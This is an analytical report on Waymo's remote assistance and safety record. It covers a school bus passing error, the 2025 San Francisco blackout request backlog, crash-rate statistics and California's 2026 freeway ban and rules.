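The fleet does worse with the hurried assistant than with no assistant, and even the perfect assistant cannot prevent the nine confident mistakes. The violations behind the recall seem to have been confident mistakes.

A company can easily underestimate h. Remote staff mostly see the cases that the software found difficult, so someone who reads ordinary street scenes almost perfectly may do much worse on these. The person and the software also rely on the same cameras, so a blocked view can mislead both. One wrong answer in Austin is not enough to estimate h for Waymo's staff.

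Referring more cases is not always safer. If the careful assistant's 2% error rate also applied to easy cases, referring all 10,000 would produce 200 mistakes instead of 29.

These totals count every mistake equally, but driving past a loading bus is much more dangerous than waiting behind a parked one. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 referred buses have active signals and 600 do not. Cars that always wait make no illegal passes but 600 unnecessary waits. If an assistant wrongly answers "No" for 2% of the active buses and judges all the others correctly, the cars avoid the 600 unnecessary waits but make eight illegal passes. Using the assistant is worthwhile only if an illegal pass is less than 75 times as bad as an unnecessary wait.

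If a car would have waited without a human answer, the answer can save time but cannot prevent an illegal pass. The NTSB has not established what the Waymo car would have done on 12 January without an answer. Waymo's cars had moved off on their own in the autumn, so this one might not have waited.

### What the question asked and what the assistant could see

The car's question covered both whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that it was some other vehicle, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or that the assistant couldn't see any signals. Software that receives only "no" cannot distinguish these meanings. Two separate questions would be clearer, especially if the assistant could also choose "I can't tell" and the car treated that as a reason to stay stopped.

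The wording also leaves out that answering "No" may send the car past children. Someone who knows this has more reason to look twice than someone who thinks they are labelling a picture. Waymo's training or the assistant's screen may have made the consequence clear, but the NTSB's preliminary report doesn't describe either, or give the assistant's response time.

There are several possible reasons for the assistant's error, though none is an official finding. Three of the passing vehicles used the lane between the Waymo car and the bus, so they may have briefly hidden the stop arms. If the assistant saw a still image, the image could have been taken between flashes of the bus's lights. Four drivers had also gone past by the time the assistant answered, which might have made the signals seem inactive.

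Nearly six weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had asked Waymo about the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. The agency also requested video of any remote involvement in the incidents and an explanation of how Waymo changes the assistants' interface.

The assistant worked in Michigan, so requiring staff to be in the United States, as critics of Waymo's Philippine team might want, would not have prevented this mistake.

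### Whether one answer should release a stopped car

A wrong "No" to the car's question sends the car past a loading bus, which is worse than the delay caused by a wrong "Yes", so it makes sense to require more evidence for "No".

One remedy is to have two people answer independently and let the car move only if both say "No". In the example with 400 active buses, two assistants who each miss 2% would both miss the same bus 0.16 times on average, if their errors were independent. But they would probably be looking at the same images, so they could make the same mistakes. If half of the eight original misses came from views that would mislead anyone, about four would remain. The extra work is modest because a first answer of "Yes" already keeps the car in place, so no second answer is needed.

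Another option is for the car to wait by default. The assistant can tell the car what is in front of it, but the car stays stopped until its own sensors detect that the bus has switched off its signals or driven away. If the car misclassifies a parked bus as a loading one, it could block a lane for a long time, so someone would have to take over such cases after a few minutes. That person could still make a mistake, but would have more time to decide and would see more than a single moment of the scene.

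The strictest remedy is to keep the car stopped whenever the software detects an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant replies. This would have worked on 12 January only if the software had detected the arms, and its question to the assistant suggests that it was unsure. The rule could instead apply whenever the software puts the probability that the signals are active above, say, 5%. That would prevent more illegal passes but cause more needless waits. The rule would also need exceptions, for instance when a police officer directs traffic past a broken-down bus, and each exception could allow a wrong answer to cause an illegal pass.

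Waiting by default seems the best starting point for school buses, because most stops are short and the car is already safe. A second reader is more useful when waiting is dangerous.

### Waymo's reply and its critics

In a brief response to the preliminary report, Waymo said it appreciated the NTSB's work, Shepardson reports. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, had defended its wider record in January, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. He said that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, that none of the incidents under investigation involved a collision, and that the company is confident it performs better than human drivers.

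Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who disputes the industry's definition of remote assistance, reaches the opposite conclusion in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, written before the preliminary report came out. He roughly estimates that Waymo's record on school bus violations is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'.

The public numbers are not enough to tell whether Waymo's cars have a better record around stopped school buses than human drivers. Peña said that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 such violations a year, or about 5,000 in half a school year. Waymo's cars committed 24 in that length of time. At that old human rate, Waymo would have the better record only if its cars made up more than about one in 200 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. The threshold would be higher if human drivers have since improved, as Peña says they have.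 NHTSA asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which a fair comparison would require.

Human drivers drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January. The last of the five had been behind the Waymo car and passed the bus only after it did. A driverless car that stays stopped can hold back the traffic behind it, so a wrong answer from the remote assistant may lead more than one vehicle to pass the bus.

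Critics also object that Waymo kept driving while it worked on the problem. In November 2025, Austin ISD demanded that the company stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient. Koopman suggests less drastic measures, such as putting safety operators in the cars or using bus-tracking software to avoid school buses. He adds that a human driver with dozens of these violations would probably have lost their licence.

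One reader replied to Koopman that driverless cars might save lives overall, even if they do worse than people in a few rare situations. That could justify keeping the service, but it is a weaker reason to reject temporary limits around school buses.

When NHTSA opened its recall query, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations depend on someone recording the violation. Koopman notes that most known cases come from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, while Atlanta relies on people noticing violations. The months without citations also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

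## Too many requests at once: the San Francisco blackout

Staying stopped would have been the safe choice for the Waymo car in Austin. But about three weeks earlier, during a blackout in San Francisco, so many Waymo cars asked for help at the same time that the remote staff could not keep up. The cars stopped and waited for human answers, and some got in the way of an ambulance, fire crews and buses.

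### The afternoon and evening of 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Exponent, the engineering firm that had studied the Cruise crash, later named moisture and surface contamination as the most likely cause of the blackout, according to *New report shows what caused San Francisco's blackout in December* (Rodríguez, 2026).

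Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company introduced these confirmations out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

The California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees driverless passenger services, asked Waymo what had gone wrong. Most of the clock times below come from the company's answer (Waymo, 2026) and from the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency also submitted on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments. The mayor's messages come from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), and the time of the public announcement comes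 from Mission Local (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some signals are already dark; Waymo reports no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo begins calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 4:00 pm | Waymo tells a newspaper that it is still serving the city |
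| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue; a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked fire engine |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher calling about the same car is still on hold with Waymo |
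| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |
| Just after 7:00 pm | Waymo announces the suspension publicly |
| 8:24 pm | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

Waymo and the city disagree about when the trouble began. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, said at a hearing that her department had problems with the fleet "almost immediately". The car outside the substation supports her account, though one blocked street does not show that requests were already piling up. Waymo has not explained why the surge came about two hours after the outage peaked. Nightfall and heavier traffic are possible reasons.

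Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area for at least part of the time. Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but does not say how many of those crossings needed an answer from a human. It also recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a conference on 9 January, the company had acknowledged only a "small number of instances" of stalled cars obstructing first responders and had treated the stoppage data as confidential.

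Some accounts, including the hearing summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), misreport the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. There were 829 vehicles, so the average was about two stops each. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour, so the figures don't show how often a dark signal left a car waiting.

### What the stopped cars did to the city

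More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to fetch the remaining vehicles, some of which had parked out of the way. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 and first responders moved two, but the city's records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car.

Moving a stopped driverless car takes several steps and keeps a firefighter from fighting fires. The firefighter first tries to direct the car with hand signals, then speaks to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the remote staff cannot move the car, they may release control so that the firefighter can.

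The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked vehicles run by Muni, the city's public transport service, and one Muni vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city believes its staff were too busy to record many other incidents.

Emergency dispatchers, who were already receiving about 40% more calls than usual, called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo's incident-response manager, Sam Cooper, later conceded that the company "did not perform well in that regard", as quoted in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls during another emergency without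 getting an effective response.

### How a queue of requests grows

Suppose a fleet sends λ requests a minute, each answer takes m minutes of somebody's time, and c people are on duty. Together they can answer c/m requests a minute. If λ stays above c/m, the backlog grows by

λ − c/m

every minute, and a new request has to wait for everything ahead of it. The wait keeps growing for as long as the excess lasts.

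Waymo has not published its request rates, so this example uses invented numbers. A fleet of 900 cars has 15 remote staff, who each take half a minute per request and together can answer 30 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request an hour. That makes 15 requests a minute, which keeps seven or eight people busy on average. If the requests are independent, the fleet needs more than 15 people only about 0.5% of the time, so 15 staff seem like enough.

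When the power fails, each car sends three requests an hour about dark traffic signals, in addition to its usual one. The fleet now sends 60 requests a minute, twice what the staff can answer, so the wait grows by a minute for every minute the surge lasts.

| Minutes into the surge | Requests keep coming at 60 a minute | Waiting cars send no new requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 waiting, 5-minute wait | 128 waiting, 4-minute wait |
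| 15 | 450 waiting, 15-minute wait | 284 waiting, 9-minute wait |
| 30 | 900 waiting, 30-minute wait | 389 waiting, 13-minute wait |
| 60 | 1,800 waiting, 60-minute wait | 442 waiting, 15-minute wait |

The middle column soon has more requests waiting than there are cars. The last column is more realistic, because a car that is waiting at one dark signal can't reach the next one. If N is the number of cars and each sends r requests a minute while driving, the number waiting, L, levels off when the cars still driving send exactly as many requests as the staff can answer:

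(N − L)r = c/m, or L = N − c/(mr).

In the example, L is 450. The queue stops growing only because half the fleet is standing in the road.

Staffing for the average works when requests are independent, as when one car is stuck behind a double-parked truck and cars across town are unaffected. A blackout gives every car the same reason to request help. A company that plans from yearly totals would hardly notice the effect, because one six-hour blackout a year would raise the example fleet's yearly requests by only about 0.2%.

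Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied a remote support centre where requests arrive in batches. The centre can keep up in the long run if requests arrive, on average, more slowly than the staff can answer them. But a large batch can still exceed the centre's capacity when it arrives. In a simple model of this kind, with seven or eight people busy on average, the standard deviation of the number busy is just under three if requests arrive singly and about 19 if they arrive in groups of 100.

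The staffing calculations assume that batches of requests arrive independently. In a blackout, when one traffic signal is dark, the next probably is too, so a centre staffed on that assumption may still have too few people.

A backlog also continues after its cause ends. If the example fleet returned to one request per car per hour, the staff would need about 24 minutes to clear the 450 waiting cars. Waymo had a harder problem after 5:55 pm, because cars returning to a depot might have to cross more dark signals. That may be one reason the city's reports peaked after the suspension, although people also take time to report a blocked street.

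In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith suspected that poor handling of the queue had made the delays worse. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, a car blocking a fire engine can wait behind hundreds of cars that are blocking nobody. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, in which case answering the car at the front may free several behind it. He was speculating, and Waymo has confirmed the backlog but not the order in which it answered requests. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since created a form of triage, which makes low-priority cars wait longer and requires someone to know which cars are in the way.

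### When stopping is the hazard

One car that hesitates at an intersection for a minute does little harm, and stopping lowers its risk of causing a crash. The harm from a long stop falls on other people, such as a patient waiting for a delayed ambulance, and a crash rate would not include that delay.

Smith has argued for four years that SAE International's standard should set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition. In his view, a car arguably belongs in Level 3 instead of Level 4 if it pauses in live traffic where a human driver would not and waits there for remote help.

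The longer a car waits, the harder it can be to move. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars idling in San Francisco's holiday traffic ran out of battery power and blocked the road for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Remote help cannot move a car with an empty battery, and it cannot reach a car if an earthquake cuts the wireless network. The city wants companies to plan for earthquakes because fires and damaged roads could leave few evacuation routes.

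A fleet can also stop all at once without a queue of requests. At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, were blocking roads (Caixin Global, 2026). A traffic officer said there were 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Nobody was hurt. One passenger said he was stuck on a ring road for nearly two hours while trucks sped past on both sides, and that the car's emergency calls kept cutting off (City News Service, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*).

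The police suspected a system failure, so more remote staff might not have helped. China then suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

### Waymo's remedy and the alternatives

Waymo chose to have its cars request help less often. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars that reach a dark signal there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", said its product director, Chinmay Jain (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also gets an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the example, the queue disappears once each car sends fewer than two requests an hour in total, so a company could still have cars request confirmation at the hardest intersections.

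This removes a human check when the streets are unusually confusing. Police directed traffic by hand at some intersections that evening, and a car that follows the four-way-stop rule there could drive against an officer's signal. The change makes the fleet less safe if the staff judged these scenes better than the cars did, but Waymo has published no error rates for either. The engineering professor William Riggs thinks cars should be able to act without the extra check in such an emergency. The remedy also applies only to power cuts, and other events, such as floods, can stop many cars at once for different reasons.

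Marking a region already applies one human judgment to many vehicles, and a company could do the same for single intersections. Suppose the example city has 100 dark signals, and staff check each one every ten minutes and share the answer with all the cars nearby. That takes ten answers a minute, which brings the total to 25 with the 15 ordinary requests. The staff can manage that many. But a wrong answer would mislead every car that received it, whereas if staff answered each car separately, one of them might catch the mistake. A shared answer is also limited to facts that are the same for every car, such as whether a signal is dark. Each car still has to detect a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

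With reserve staff, a company could keep checking each request individually. The example fleet would need 30 people to keep pace with requests during the blackout, four times the number who are busy on an ordinary day. Most would have little to do until the next emergency. Calling them in from home might take too long, because the queue is close to its maximum after half an hour. Hurried staff might also approve requests without looking properly, as people do with long streams of permission prompts. Jain told the city's supervisors that Waymo can adjust its staffing to demand, but KQED reports that Cooper could not say how many people the company had added for surges.

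Staffing in proportion to the fleet does not solve the problem either. With 1,800 cars and 30 staff, the wait would be the same as in the example, but 900 cars would be stopped in the streets instead of 450.

Cars could also pull off the road before they send a question. A car in a parking space can wait 15 minutes without blocking an ambulance. But the passenger loses time, and a car in a traffic jam may have nowhere to pull over. The manoeuvre also has risks, as the Cruise crash showed. Alternatively, a car could send its question while still approaching the intersection. Daw and colleagues describe a system in which staff answer questions about several simulated futures before the car reaches any of them. This allows more time for answers but requires more questions, and traffic may have changed by the time the car arrives.

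Suspending service early removes cars from the queue. By 3 pm, about 30% of the city had no power, according to CBS News' *Major outage leaves more than 130,000 customers in San Francisco without power*. If Waymo had stopped taking passengers then, it would have had two hours to clear the streets before the surge, and the ambulance and the fire engine near Grant Avenue might have got through. This was harder to see at the time. Early suspension also takes rides away from people who may have few other ways to travel, and sometimes the emergency never comes.

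The city asked for more direct control as well. At 5:32 and 5:37 pm, its dispatchers had sent the companies messages to avoid the area of the Grant Avenue fire, and the fire and emergency departments want such messages to go directly into Waymo's software. Cooper would not commit to that at the hearing. The city also asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size and exercises to test those plans.

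Waymo has since suspended service several times because of weather, but not always early enough to keep its cars out of floodwater. Five days after the blackout, it paused service for a flash-flood warning (KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that the May 2026 suspension came only after Waymo cars had driven onto flooded roads. On 18 November, Waymo reduced its San Francisco fleet before a storm but kept some cars running until about 11 am. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that at least five cars got stuck on flooded streets.

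Before the next storms, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service at 4 am on 23 November to keep roads clear for emergency crews (Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026)). It had several days of forecasts, but a substation fire can't be forecast, so an early suspension would have to rely on signs such as the sudden rise in requests that Waymo's new alert detects. In December, that rise came at about 5 pm, less than 15 minutes before the ambulance set out.

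## Waymo's crash record and its freeway suspension

Waymo argues that it is safer than human drivers mainly by citing its crash rate, which doesn't count incidents such as a stopped robotaxi blocking an ambulance. The company does well by that measure, but in November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways because they had kept entering lanes closed for construction after two rounds of fixes.

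### Waymo's crashes and those of human drivers

Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company's figures in December 2025 were 91% and 80%, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

On the newer figures, Waymo's rate of serious crashes is 5% of the human rate, down from 9%. Serious crashes are rare, so a few more or fewer can change the percentage a lot, and a large reduction can be less certain than a smaller one based on more crashes. To illustrate with invented counts, suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same miles and the fleet had two. The reduction would be 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 99%. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury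 crashes and the fleet had 180, the reduction would be 82%, with an interval of about 79% to 85%.

Waymo's own researchers have published peer-reviewed comparisons of this kind. In a 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving, matched by vehicle type, road type and location. They found that Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, so outsiders can check them. But the data end in January 2025, ten months before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public.

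The result of any such comparison depends on the human benchmark. Robotaxi companies have to report even minor crashes, while many human drivers never report a scraped bumper to the police, so comparing all crashes makes robotaxis look worse than they are. Counting only injuries or serious crashes reduces this problem. The average human driver is also an easier standard to beat than an alert professional driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting.

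Part of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes could come from cars driving empty. A robotaxi on its way to a pick-up may have nobody inside who could be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always contains at least a driver. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, but only 32.3 million of them with passengers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. Empty cars would not explain fewer injuries among pedestrians and cyclists.

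Independent figures support the general direction of Waymo's claim but not its exact size. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled last year because the company put more cars on the road. Raw counts are therefore misleading. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes reported in the state by 19 November, but that is roughly the share to expect from the company with by far the largest service.

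Blame is harder to measure than injuries. The Assembly's paper cites a journal article which found that 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Leaving these out as the fault of the driver behind could miss crashes that the autonomous car helped cause. NHTSA investigated Cruise after several rear-end collisions because its cars seemed to brake hard for no good reason, and Cruise later recalled the software.

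### The rule of three and fatal crashes

Fatal crashes matter most, but they are the hardest to compare because even a large fleet has very few. The Assembly's paper counts two deaths and seven crashes with serious injuries among all automated vehicle crashes reported to NHTSA since 2021.

If a fleet has had no fatal crash at all, a shortcut called the rule of three gives the highest rate that is still plausible. Suppose fatal crashes happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). This probability falls to 5% when

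e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

If a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on its fatal crash rate is about 3/n per mile. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no fatal crashes over that distance would be less than 5%.

Human drivers in the United States have very roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a fleet drove Waymo's 61.5 million California miles without a fatal crash, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be 4.9 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate. That record would be consistent with a fleet much safer than human drivers or one considerably more dangerous.

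The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive for the upper bound to equal the human rate, or half of it.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than the human one | Miles needed to show half the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million | 600 million |
| 1 | 474 million | 949 million |
| 2 | 630 million | 1,259 million |

Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week in autumn 2025. At that rate, 300 million miles would take almost three years, though the fleet has since grown. The company would replace its software many times in that period. Adding up the miles assumes that every version carried the same risk of a fatal crash, but one bad update could raise that risk and make the older miles irrelevant.

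Safety researchers also count injuries and airbag deployments because they are more common than deaths and can be compared sooner. If injury crashes fall by 80%, fatal ones have probably fallen too. But that inference is weaker for an unusual failure, such as driving at speed into a place where people are working on foot.

### Freeway construction zones in 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, it prepared by using synthetic scenarios that varied the behaviour of its own car and other road users, and by working out protocols with the California Highway Patrol. The first dates in the table come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA. The November dates come mainly from Kelety (2026), *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways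 after ban in California*, and Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A Waymo car in Phoenix drives past ramp closure signs into a construction zone |
| 19 April | Five more entries of the same kind in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter freeway lanes under construction in the Bay Area |
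| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 25 June | Freeway service begins to resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass a Highway Patrol traffic break in San Francisco |
| 9 November | Three more incidents in closed lanes |
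| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from freeways; Waymo stops freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

Elliot Slade, one of the passengers in May, was travelling home to San Francisco with his fiancée. He told reporters that he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car "sped up". CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that police chased the car until it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

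The June recall covered all 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver, and Waymo estimated that every one had the defect. It attributed the defect to software that sometimes failed to recognise construction zones and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In May, the cars had passed between the cones marking off the closed lane. A car may do this even after detecting the cones if it treats a slow or merging vehicle beside it as the greater danger. The school bus recall had a similar cause, in that the software let one sensible rule override another.

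Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, and all the vehicles had it by 29 June. The first version of the report, submitted to NHTSA on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms, but the version of 2 July gave more detail. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also found better ways to keep cars away from planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

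Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them, for example while someone removes debris from the road. There may be no sign or cone. During the traffic break on 6 November, the Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Hogan's first traffic break had confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car.

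The two recalls of 19 November appear to cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, including those with its newer sixth-generation system. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision. The Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo finished installing a fix for the intersection problem on 6 November. At the end of the month it was still working on the freeway problem, and its only remedy so far was to keep the cars off freeways.

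### Why a good average and an "imminent hazard" can both be right

A crash rate averages over all the miles a fleet drives, and very few of those miles are near a closed freeway lane. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles, of which 10,000 are on the approach to a closure. Human drivers would have four injury crashes per million miles, or 400 in all. On ordinary roads the fleet has 82% fewer, or 72. Near closures, its crash rate is 100 times the human rate, so it has four crashes in those 10,000 miles. The total is 76, which is still 81% fewer than human drivers would have.

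So a severe fault lowers the headline figure by one percentage point, which is less than the figure's normal uncertainty. All the added risk falls on the small group of people working behind traffic cones, who gain nothing from city streets being safer on average.

Waymo's crash record also comes mostly from city streets, and a low injury rate there is weak evidence of how safe its cars are at 65 miles per hour. Its freeway service was a year old when the state acted, had stopped twice in that time, and had reached Austin only in September.

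California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told reporters that the cars had repeatedly entered "active construction zones where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present", and that the latest entries came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The department therefore had reason to doubt both the software and Waymo's process for deciding in June that the software was ready.

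According to Potter, Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, and called them "largely isolated incidents". Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the company described the November recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology as it moves to more complex driving. Waymo can also point out that it reported the entries to the federal agency, stopped freeway rides in states that had not asked it to, and has kept a low crash rate for years.

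Nobody was hurt, which is good news but weak evidence of safety. The rule of three applies to entries as well as miles, but the exact formula is slightly better for small numbers. If each entry has a probability c of ending in a collision, the chance of no collision in 11 entries is (1 − c)^11, which is still 5% when c is 24%. Eleven entries without a collision are therefore consistent with a collision rate of almost one in four. The true risk is probably much lower because the cars are good at avoiding obstacles, but 11 entries are too few to show that.

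"Isolated" is also hard to reconcile with the dates, because 15 of the 24 entries that Waymo reported in its recalls happened on three days. Waymo's better argument is that a ban could cause more crashes than it prevents if its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways overall, because some passengers will drive themselves or hire a human driver instead. Testing this would require Waymo's crash rate on freeways alone and the number of Waymo freeway trips that passengers have replaced with human-driven ones.

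A narrower restriction, such as a ban on freeway driving at night, would not have covered the car's failure at the traffic break, where there was no construction zone. The department might have chosen such a ban if most closures happen at night.

### One fault in every car

Waymo's cars share their software, so if one misreads an arrangement of cones, the next one to arrive will probably misread it too. When a human driver enters a closed lane, other drivers are no more likely to make the same mistake, and the authorities can take away that driver's licence.

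Suppose ten cars reach each closure, and on average one car in ten enters it. If the cars have human drivers who make mistakes independently, five or more will enter at only about one closure in 600. If the cause is a software fault that depends on the layout of the cones, all ten cars might avoid nine closures and then all enter the tenth. The average is the same, but workers could face a line of cars instead of just one. The seven entries on 18 May look more like the result of a shared software fault than of independent mistakes.

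This also makes the earlier calculation about collisions too favorable to Waymo. Three cars that enter the same closure within a short time, with the workers in the same places, provide less information than three that enter different closures.

Engineers can repair a shared fault in every car at once. Waymo tried to do this for 4,000 cars in two weeks with its June update, and no campaign could retrain that many human drivers so quickly. If the first car to meet an unexpected closure sends a warning to the others, the rest of the fleet can also avoid its mistake that same night. But an update that introduces a new fault spreads it just as quickly. The travel assistants in earlier tests showed a similar difference between failing at random and failing on a fixed set of hard tasks. A passenger who has taken 50 uneventful freeway rides has learned little about how the car would handle a closure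 if none of those rides passed one.

### California's rules of April 2026

Until April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke the permit of a company that broke its rules. After a series of incidents in August 2023, it had to ask Cruise to halve its fleet because it had no power to order a reduction. Under the regulations adopted on 28 April 2026, it can also restrict a company's fleet size, operating area, road types, hours, speed or weather conditions, and require a person in the vehicle. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem.

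The freeway order restricts the type of road Waymo can use, so the company could continue to carry passengers on city streets. Under the old rules, the department would have had to choose between suspending a service that provides more than half a million trips a week and relying on another voluntary promise.

The grounds for taking away a permit include an "imminent hazard" and an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Both phrases refer to possible harm, so the department can act before anyone is hurt. But the regulations do not define "unreasonable risk", according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A company therefore can't know in advance how many harmless incidents would lead the department to take away its permit.

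Police officers can now give a company a "notice of noncompliance" when one of its vehicles breaks a traffic law. The notice records the alleged violation, the time and place, and confirmation that the automated system was driving. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer believed the car was a clear danger to others. The Assembly's paper dates this power from 1 January 2026, while Particle.news' *California Lets Police Ticket Driverless Cars, Clears Testing for Autonomous Trucks* gives 1 July. By either date, the power was in force when the cars entered US 101.

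Companies also have new duties towards emergency crews, listed in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026):

- They must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Dispatchers waited far longer for Waymo during the San Francisco blackout.
- They must give first responders access to a system for overriding the vehicle by hand.
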